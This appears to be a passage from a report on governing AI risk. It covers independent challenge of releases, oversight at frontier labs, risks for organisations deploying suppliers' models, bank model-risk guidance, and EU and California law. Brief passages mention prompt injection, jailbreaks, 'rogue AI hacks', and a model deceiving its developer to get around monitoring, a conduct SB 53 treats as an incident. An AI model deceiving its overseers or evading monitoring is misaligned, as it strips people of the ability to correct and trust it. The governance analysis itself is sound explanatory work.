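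The committee chooses the limit and also orders the larger test. The new version will go to the departments with the longest records, where the old version performs worst. The medical director could instead ask the board committee to raise the tolerance to 42, but decides not to. The chief nurse votes against the release because she doubts that tired staff will catch 90% of errors, and the committee records her reason.

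| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Use the new version for all 200,000 summaries a year |
| Evidence | Two serious errors in 3,000 summaries; all scores and both faulty summaries attached |
| Objection | Chief risk officer: up to 42 errors a year at the 95% upper bound |
| Owner's reply | The old version omits material from long records |
| Decision | Release for up to 95,000 summaries a year, in named departments |
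| Who decided | Risk committee, with one vote against; the chief nurse doubts the 10% miss rate |
| Conditions | Test 6,300 more summaries within three months; measure the miss rate on night shifts |
| Lapses if | The model or prompt changes, use exceeds the limit, or new evidence worsens either rate |

**A reviewer raises a concern.** A week later, one of the nurses who scored the summaries reports a changed score through the protected channel. She had marked a third error as serious, and someone changed it to minor the day before the team submitted its results. The internal auditor compares the original scores with the submitted ones, reads the summary and agrees with her.

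With three serious errors, the upper bound rises to about 0.26%. At 95,000 summaries a year, clinicians could act on about 25 errors, so the approval lapses. The chief risk officer suspends the new version until the committee meets again. The committee can approve no more than about 77,000 summaries a year without going to the board. The auditor tells the board committee what happened and recommends that nobody on a project team be able to change a score without leaving a record.

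The change may have been an honest disagreement about one summary, and correcting the estimate doesn't require proof of bad faith. But without the original scores, the auditor would have had only conflicting accounts from the nurse and the team.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's structure gives the challengers less power than the hospital's does. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

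The advisory group partly serves as a second line, but it cannot stop a release if leadership disagrees. The board committee is a stronger check. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The committee can use that power only if it hears about a dispute before the release. Whenever leadership rejects a recommendation from the advisory group, the committee should therefore receive both sides' reasons before the company proceeds.

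Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees the systemic risks of OpenAI's most capable models "for EU purposes". OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of those models in the EU. A separate American company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance in California. The framework does not set out how the Irish board would stop a release that the American leadership wanted. A board with legal duties of its own may still ask harder questions than an advisory group, if its members are independent and informed enough.

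OpenAI must also assess at least once every 12 months whether the framework is still adequate, given changes in the law, models' capabilities and industry practice, as well as incidents elsewhere. If it finds that it has not followed the EU's code of practice, it must write and carry out a plan to correct this. Because OpenAI's own legal department decides which factors matter for the assessment and oversees the resulting changes, the assessment is a useful management review but not an independent audit.

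The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes to the framework. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for their approval. Within 30 days of a change, it publishes a change log entry giving its reasons. The log makes it easier to spot a company loosening a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. However, outsiders may not see the change until a month after it takes effect, when the model may already be on sale.

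### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, which analysed version 3.0, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and an outside party reviews each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. Staff with ordinary clearance can also read the unredacted risk reports, so many people who know the models can notice mistakes or omissions, although an employee may be reluctant to contradict the company.

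Anthropic's board must approve a risk report only if the decision to go ahead depends partly on the model's marginal risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, must then approve the report too. This is a sensible place for a stronger check, because a company under competitive pressure will find the argument that "others are doing it anyway" attractive. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could also require the board to approve any model above a certain level of capability.

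Anthropic strengthened the Trust in April 2026 with version 3.2 of the policy, which lets the trustees request an outside review of a risk report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief them regularly. The policy has changed twice since then, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

The Trust's main power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The company's seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it can opt out of some requirements for independent directors. Its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs the board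 that oversees her and the other executives.

Opinions differ on how strong a check the Trust is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Even if they weren't overruled, the trustees would find it hard to stop a particular training run, because they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. Their newer rights to briefings and outside reviews may matter more from month to month.

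Anthropic's August risk report also has a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. A model may well find errors in a long report that a tired person would miss. But the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted, so Claude's review cannot count as independent.

Google DeepMind relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of councils that might approve the company's response plan when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The power to approve plans gives these councils more authority than a group that only recommends them. But Google joined the three names with "and/or", so an outsider could not tell which council would decide about a given model, or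 what would happen if two of them disagreed. The AGI Safety Council was also to review how well the company carried out the framework, a job that in a three-line structure would go to people who had not approved the plans.

Final authority over DeepMind rests with the board of its parent company, Alphabet, which also oversees search, advertising and other businesses. But Alphabet already had an internal audit department when Schuett wrote in 2022, while smaller AI laboratories usually had none. He recommended that big companies have a sub-team or a few members of their existing audit team focus on AI, and that laboratories set up an internal audit function.

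These differences affect who would prevail in a dispute over a release. At OpenAI, people who challenge a release need to take their objections to the board committee. At Anthropic, they may also be able to take them to the trustees. At Google DeepMind, a council may be able to refuse approval itself, but outsiders know less about who would make that decision. None of the three companies has published enough to show how often anyone has stopped or changed a release.

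### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". This mainly meant protecting the model's weights better and improving its alignment. No incident prompted the delay.

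Amodei writes "we recently decided" and names no person or committee. As chief executive, he could normally make such a decision himself, though the board could overrule or replace him. Since April, the scaling policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. So Anthropic had the authority to delay, but the announcement does not show whether anyone other than its executives had a say.

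No published rule appears to have required the delay. The promise to delay that Anthropic retained in February applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Amodei wrote in the same announcement that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. But under version 3.0, meeting that threshold committed the company to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, and GovAI notes that Anthropic calls these goals "no hard commitments".

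A voluntary delay has some advantages. It let Anthropic act on a concern that its rules had not anticipated, before anything went wrong. Anthropic also acted alone, though a month earlier Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did.

The drawback of leaving a delay to an executive's discretion is that the executive can also decide against it or end it early. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The announcement does not name a test for satisfactory progress or a person outside the project who will judge it. In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026), when discussing earlier slowdowns, that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing"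 rather than ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting Amodei set the pace at all, because his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay had changed anything, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend that time on post-training anyway. Outsiders cannot answer this without seeing the original schedule. An embedded evaluator or an internal auditor could check it in an afternoon, which is a good reason to have both.

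The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues during it (reported in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The group expects more from a rule that Amodei announced at the same time. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. If it kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, this would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

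*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. It explains that researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's own model, so it is not independent confirmation. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and argues that companies should stop rather than slow down.

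Gaining two or three days from a six-week delay does little to slow AI down, and Amodei did present the delay as a substantial step in pacing the frontier. But the number of days gained is a less suitable measure of his other aim, improving security. If better security stops someone from stealing the weights in February, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day they would have without it. Anthropic could show whether its security improved by publishing what it changed during the six weeks and having an outside assessor confirm the improvements.

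### Vetoes, expertise and small firms

If a committee can only advise, a chief executive under pressure can overrule it and release the model on schedule. Schuett cites research on banks which found that people in the first line often had incentives to put profit before safety, and that risk staff who worked closely with them could come to share their attitude to risk. Advisers may also soften their objections so that they will be consulted again.

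Advice can still change a decision if it is recorded and reaches someone senior to the decision-maker. An executive who overrules a written warning has to be ready to explain that choice to the board, and perhaps later to a court. But this works only if the board sees the warning in time. An advisory committee whose reports go no further than the chief executive probably changes little.

If the risk officer has a permanent veto, the project team may stop feeling responsible for the risk because they expect somebody else to catch any mistake. People may also hide evidence that would trigger a strict rule. GovAI reports that one reason Anthropic gave for abandoning its old promise to pause was that being forced to stop created an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A temporary hold avoids much of this trouble because it gives the objector enough power to be heard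 but leaves the final decision with people who have to answer for both the benefits and the harm.

Independent reviewers often know less than the people they review. Risk staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them and not realise it. Internal audit depends heavily on the skill of individual auditors, and in 2022 Schuett described AI auditing as a profession still in its infancy. For example, an auditor from a bank may not notice that a prompt change invalidated a test.

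Many important questions, however, require little knowledge of how to train a model. In the hospital's dispute, the chief risk officer needed to know how to calculate an upper bound, and the auditor needed to compare two lists of scores. For harder questions, the organisation can borrow an engineer from another product or hire an outside specialist. A borrowed engineer will understand the system sooner but may hesitate to criticise a future colleague. Putting an engineer and a professional auditor on the same review therefore works better than looking for one person with every quality needed.

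Better reviewers will not settle every dispute. METR's specialists still found much of the evidence at Anthropic ambiguous. Greater independence can stop a company from presenting such evidence as reassuring, even though it can't produce a clear answer.

A small firm that cannot afford three departments can still use the three lines model, which requires separate tasks more than separate departments. The online shop might have twelve employees, none of whom has ever worked in risk management. The head of payments can own the risk of undeserved refunds. The finance manager, who gains nothing from launching the assistant early, can challenge the test results and delay the launch until the two of them have spoken to the owner. Once a year, an outside accountant or a technically minded friend of the business can pick 50 refunds at random and check them against the policy. Schuett likewise suggests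 that a small AI laboratory without internal auditors give at least one person the duties of the third line.

This arrangement is weaker than a bank's because the finance manager eats lunch with the head of payments and both depend on the owner for their jobs. A firm with only two or three people cannot really separate the lines. It should compensate by giving the assistant less power, for example by setting a refund limit in ordinary code, which works just as well when nobody is available to challenge the person who set it.

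## Organisations that build on someone else's model

The shop can cap refunds in ordinary code, and the hospitals can limit who uses the summaries, but neither can change the underlying model, which they bought from a supplier. Both will still have to answer to a customer or patient if it fails.

### What a deployer cannot see or control

Suppliers usually don't disclose what they trained a model on. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) explain in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* that a deployer then has to look for problems such as bias by prompting the model and examining many outputs. This can reveal biased answers, but it can't show whether the supplier had the right to use someone's photographs. A hospital also can't tell whether a model saw published case reports in training, so testing the model on those reports may be unreliable.

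The deployer also can't use the model's internals to explain an error. With most commercial models, it can only send text over the internet and get text back. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model has all the model's numbers, but it still can't read them to find out why "severe" became "moderate".

Suppliers keep some details of their safeguards secret because a full description would help attackers. A hospital may therefore discover only by accident that the supplier's filter blocks summaries mentioning an overdose. It also can't calculate how much protection its own filter adds, because it doesn't know which requests the supplier's filter misses.

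The supplier decides when to update the model, tighten a filter or retire the version that the hospitals tested. Vendors of conventional software also push updates, but a model's supplier can't list every change in behaviour that an update causes.

### Embedded and enacted risks

Researchers at the MIT Center for Information Systems Research interviewed 62 data and technology executives and divided the risks of generative AI into two types (Stackpole, *Where to look for generative AI risks*). Embedded risks come with the tool and arise from its training data, the model's behaviour and the supplier's updates. Enacted risks come from the organisation's choices about how to set up and use the tool.

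Suppose a hiring manager uses a generative AI tool to draft a job description. The draft may repeat biased wording from old job advertisements in the training data, which is an embedded risk. The manager creates an enacted risk by pasting a confidential business plan into the prompt. Connecting the tool to company files can create further enacted risks. For example, if the manager asks about typical salaries, the tool might reveal what the executives earn, using a file that the manager always had permission to open but had never found.

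An organisation can reduce embedded risks by testing the tool independently and negotiating with the supplier, and enacted risks through its own rules and technical controls. However, the boundary between the two depends on what the organisation buys. It is responsible for mistakes in the standing instructions it writes for a model, but if it buys a finished assistant, it may never see the instructions.

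Many incidents involve both types. In the cracked kettle case, the model wrongly applied advice about teapots, but the shop had given it the teapot guide and had never tested the model on product safety. The shop could fix its part without waiting for a better model.

### An inventory that includes unapproved tools

A deployer's process starts with a list of every generative AI tool in use. Stackpole recommends recording the model behind each tool, how the organisation maintains the system prompt, which data the tool can reach and where a person must review the output. The list should also name the version, the owner and the fallback.

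The hardest tools to list are those that nobody approved. A nurse might paste a discharge letter into a free chatbot on her phone. An accounting program might gain an AI assistant in a routine update, without anyone at the business choosing it. Managers can find some of these tools by checking expense claims, network logs and browser extensions, and more by asking staff, provided they promise not to punish honest answers.

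If a nurse uses an unapproved chatbot, a ban alone may just teach staff to hide what they use. It is better to find out what she needed the chatbot for and give her an approved tool that does the same job.

### Deriving risks from the use

Organisations used to train a separate model for each problem, so managing the model and managing its use were almost the same task. Now one model can serve many purposes, and Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM Research argue that its use should determine which risks matter. A false statement may be harmless in a summary of a film review but expensive in a summary of a legal contract.

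One approach divides a system into six parts: the use case (a broad domain, such as hiring), the specific use, the context, the data, the model and the prompt. Each part can add its own risks. An organisation that builds on someone else's model could apply this approach to two uses of that model.

| | Drafting slogans for the marketing team | Answering customers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An employee reads every draft | Customers read the answers directly |
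| Data | Product descriptions | Order records and personal details |
| Prompt | Staff write all of it | Strangers write part of it, so prompt injection is possible |
| False statements | Minor, because staff can discard a bad draft | Serious, because a customer may use a dangerous product |
| Copied wording | Serious, because a slogan may infringe a competitor's rights | Usually minor |

A published list such as NIST's twelve risks would be the same for both columns. The shop can rank the risks only by considering who will rely on the output and for what.

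Piorkowski and colleagues point out that an organisation that finds a new use for a model can reuse its earlier assessment and examine only the parts that differ. This saves work, but the earlier assessment holds only until someone fine-tunes the model or the supplier updates it. Their framework is an initial design, which they demonstrate on a small set of risks.

### Testing on the organisation's own tasks

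A supplier's benchmarks rarely match how a deployer uses the model, so the deployer needs its own test cases, taken from real messages and kept private. It can rerun them after each update and compare the two versions case by case, which detects smaller differences than comparing total scores.

Suppose the old version failed 40 of 1,000 cases and the new one fails 58. On the totals alone, the difference could plausibly be chance. But the shop looks closer and finds that the new version fixed 12 of the old failures and introduced 30 new ones:

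40 − 12 + 30 = 58

If the two versions were equally good, each of the 42 changed results would be as likely to be an improvement as a new failure, and the probability of 30 or more new failures would be about 0.4%. The update has almost certainly made the assistant worse on this kind of message. The shop can make this comparison even if the supplier has withdrawn the old version, as long as it saved the old results.

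### Contracts, owners and fallbacks

Stackpole recommends contract terms that require transparency and notice of changes. A hospital group might ask for the following.

| Term | What to ask for | What to do if the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Change notice | 30 days' warning before the model or its filters change, with the old version still available | Choose a fixed version if there is one, and run the test cases every week |
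| Incident reports | Notice within 72 hours of a breach, a serious new jailbreak or a fault affecting medical use | Follow public reports, and limit the data and tools the model can reach |
| Evidence | Safety test results, with the exact settings | Treat the supplier's safeguards as unproven |
| Withdrawal | Six months' warning before a version disappears | Keep a tested alternative ready |

The contract should define an incident, because a supplier may regard a new jailbreak as routine. It should also exempt emergency fixes from the 30-day wait, so that the supplier doesn't have to leave a dangerous flaw open for a month.

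A twelve-person company will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms, but it can still choose between suppliers and decide how much the model is allowed to do.

The supplier's notices should go to the tool's owner. The owner should work in the department that uses the tool, because a purchasing manager doesn't see its mistakes. Stackpole also recommends logging prompts, outputs and human interventions wherever generative AI influences a decision. The owner can often use this log to tell whether an error came from the supplier's model or the organisation's own prompt.

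The organisation also needs a way to work without the tool. The shop could bring back its old refund form. The hospitals' doctors could read the original notes, but if that takes 15 minutes longer per patient, 200 patients a day would take 50 extra hours of doctors' time. The hospitals should therefore decide in advance which patients can wait, and practise by turning the tool off for a morning. Switching to a second model could be quicker, but the organisation would need to write a prompt for it and test it before the emergency.

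### How banks manage the risk of models

Banks have long used statistical models to value investments, measure risk and decide how much capital they need, and they buy many of these models from vendors. For fifteen years, the main US guidance on managing such models was SR 11-7, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

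SR 11-7 attributes model risk mainly to fundamental errors in the model and to incorrect use or misunderstanding of its limits. These causes correspond roughly to embedded and enacted risks.

Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts which borrowers will default on their loans. Under SR 11-7, people who didn't develop the model and don't use it should normally validate it. They first examine its conceptual soundness, for example by asking why it uses income but not savings. They then monitor whether it still suits the bank's customers and products. In outcomes analysis, they compare predictions with results. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 300 did, the bank may need to adjust or replace it.

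Validation is part of what SR 11-7 calls effective challenge, in which objective, informed people look for a model's limitations and get them corrected. These people need the right incentives and enough competence and influence. The bank also keeps an inventory of models in use, under development or recently retired, and reviews each model at least once a year. All of this applies to vendors' models too. RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* quotes the OCC's version of the guidance, which also requires a contingency plan in case a vendor's model is no longer available.

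The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps validation, effective challenge, the model inventory and the principle that banks should validate vendors' models. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it drops the minimum of one review a year. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance.

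The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their existing risk management to choose controls for these technologies. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, says the agencies plan to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

Even SR 11-7 had not clearly covered generative AI, because it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, and a chatbot's reply is not a quantitative estimate. However, a footnote said banks should also control qualitative methods rigorously.

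In November, the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. OCC (2026) suggests that controls should depend more on the consequences of failure than on technical sophistication, which is a sensible principle for any deployer. For example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have similar material. In September the regulators' umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

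### Where generative AI strains the old requirements

Now suppose the bank uses a supplier's generative model to summarise loan applications for its credit officers.

| SR 11-7 requirement | Difficulty with the summary tool | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | The bank can't see the training data, and nobody can fully explain an answer | Examine the choice of model, the prompt and the retrieved documents, and compare several models |
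| Outcomes analysis | A summary has no later result to compare it with | Have people check a sample against the original applications |
| Review at least once a year | The supplier may update the model several times between reviews | Test again after each change, and monitor continuously |
| Effective challenge | The bank's experts have little influence over the supplier | Give them the power to restrict or stop the use |
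| Inventory | One model may have dozens of uses, each with its own prompt | List every use separately, and name the model behind it |

Outcomes analysis is probably the hardest part of validation to apply to a generative model. Repayment of a loan doesn't show that the summary was accurate, because the credit officer may have approved the loan despite a false statement. The bank therefore has to judge the text directly. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (2025) adapts outcomes analysis to cover factual errors and correct answers that use unacceptable language. It treats prompt design as part of conceptual soundness.

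Annual reviews are easier to adapt. *Responsible Innovation* (2025) describes financial institutions moving towards continuous monitoring and repeated validation after deployment. Critics who portray SR 11-7 as a single test before launch exaggerate the difference, because it already included ongoing monitoring. The change is that the supplier can now alter the model without the bank's agreement.

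Banks' inventories of third parties may become less complete just as banks need them more. On 11 September, US agencies proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on suppliers and other third parties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks could choose not to keep extensive inventories of low-risk relationships, such as those for clerical work. They would still be liable for what third parties do when carrying out regulated banking activities. The agencies will accept comments until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

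The proposal would spare banks some pointless paperwork, but a supplier's risk can change suddenly. For example, a transcription service might start sending meeting recordings to a generative model. A bank that leaves such suppliers out of its main inventory should still ask them to report any new use of generative AI.

### A pilot that reduced confabulation

There is little measured evidence that better governance makes a generative AI system more accurate. One of the few results comes from *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (*Journal of Operational Risk*), which proposes six groups of controls and emphasises continuous supervision and prompts that auditors can inspect.

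The researchers ran a controlled pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. They used one fixed version of GPT-4 (GPT-4-0613) so that updates could not affect the comparison. With structured governance, the confabulation rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1%, a reduction of about 78%. The reported p-value is below 0.001, so a difference this large would be very unlikely if governance had no effect.

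The reduction is large, but a bank should not expect the same result. The model dates from June 2023, and newer models may have a different error rate to begin with. The model may also have been trained on some of the public documents, and these may be easier than a bank's own records, which can be incomplete or contradictory.

The sample is also small, at 100 excerpts. A rate of 14.2% can't be a count of excerpts out of 100, so the researchers must have counted smaller units, such as individual statements or repeated answers. Statements about the same excerpt tend to be right or wrong together, so a thousand statements from 100 excerpts would be weaker evidence than a thousand from separate documents.

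The experiment kept the model version fixed, which made it cleaner but excluded one of a deployer's main problems. Controls that work on one version may work less well after the supplier changes the model. Comparing two overall rates also doesn't show which controls helped, so a bank that copies only the cheapest ones might get little of the benefit.

Even an error rate of 3.1% may be too high. If 3.1% of statements were false and the bank's summaries contained 10,000 statements a day, about 310 would be false each day. The bank could try controls similar to those in the pilot, then measure the error rate on its own documents with and without the controls.

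### When many organisations depend on the same model

A careful deployer can still suffer from a fault that affects all of a supplier's customers. An update might make a model worse at reading dates, a new jailbreak might work on every product built on that model, or the service might go down.

Suppose 100 banks use generative AI to screen payments for fraud, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure. If they use separate models that fail independently, an average of one bank fails each year, and ten or more fail in the same year less than once in a million years. If all 100 use one model and its faults affect them all, the average is still one bank a year, but all 100 fail together about once a century.

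Simultaneous failures are usually worse than the same number of separate ones. When one bank stops processing payments, its customers may be able to use another, and when one hospital's system fails, neighbouring hospitals can take some patients. If all the banks or hospitals have the same fault, none has spare capacity to help the others.

When organisations build on the same model, a person wrongly rejected by one may also be wrongly rejected by the others. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10% of good loan applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject 1 good applicant in 100,000. If they use the same model in the same way, all five could reject 1 in 10.

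Organisations still have good reasons to share a model. A large supplier can afford better security than most of its customers, notice an attack across many accounts, and protect everyone with one repair. If the shared model had a 0.2% chance of failure a year instead of 1%, the average number of failures would fall by four-fifths. Sharing would then be the better choice unless 100 simultaneous failures did more than five times as much harm as 100 separate ones. They might in payments or emergency care, but probably not in a tool that drafts slogans.

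Suppliers can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few customers first. Deployers can keep a fallback that doesn't depend on the same model. Buying from a second vendor may not provide one, since a bank's fraud screen, chatbot and document reader may come from three companies that all build on one developer's model. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses if their training data is similar.

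The Federal Reserve's new guidance asks banks to consider aggregate risk, including shared data and methods that could make several models fail at once. The guidance excludes generative AI, although this idea fits it well. The OCC's framework doesn't require banks to add up their AI risks, but Morrison Foerster notes that internal reports may cover concentrations, meaning heavy reliance on one supplier or model.

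No single bank can tell how many others depend on the same model. The model's supplier knows its direct customers but may not know who uses the products those customers build. Regulators could learn more by combining the banks' inventories, but only if those inventories list the model behind each product.

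## What the law requires and how published frameworks score

Some laws also apply directly to developers. The European Union and California now require companies that train the most capable models to write down how they manage severe risks and to report certain incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The hospitals and the shop have no duties under these rules, but they rely on suppliers that do.

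### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). The developer must then run tests that include simulated attacks, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

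A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the law's requirements in more detail. Developers don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Signatories must write a framework that meets set criteria for risk management and supply it to the EU's AI Office, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. They must also submit a Model Report for each model, normally before it goes on the market. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risk.

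The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. After learning that its model was involved, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

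However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that the exemption covers an incident during a test, such as the Hugging Face breach, even when the incident harms an outside company.

The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. According to Irigoyen and colleagues, Article 9 requires providers of AI systems for these uses to run a documented risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

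### California's rules

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 does not create new liability for harm from AI, require developers to build in a way to shut models down, or make cloud computing companies check who their customers are. Critics had objected that SB 1047 would do all three, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

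The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. This threshold is ten times the EU's, although later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

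A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

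When a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

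The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

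A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it.

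This definition left out the most prominent AI incident of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers the gap a mistake.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in August and then served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued the company, alleging that it misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

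Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $300 million in revenue and a sufficiently large model must still report critical incidents, but the law sets no penalty if it doesn't.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks when they disclose such a risk or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

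| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Above 10²⁶; most duties also require revenue over $500 million |
| Written documents | Framework, and a report on each model | Framework on ten topics, and a report on each model |
| Who sees them | The AI Office; the public may get summaries | The public, with redactions; the state gets summaries of internal risks |
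| First incident report | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

### How twelve frameworks scored

A duty to publish a framework achieves little if the framework contains little of substance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, scored the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, giving 780 scores in total. One criterion, for example, is whether a framework states a risk tolerance, at least in words.

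Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". The researchers published a quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score. The four dimensions in the table count equally towards the total.

| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating | Mitigating | Governing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
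| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
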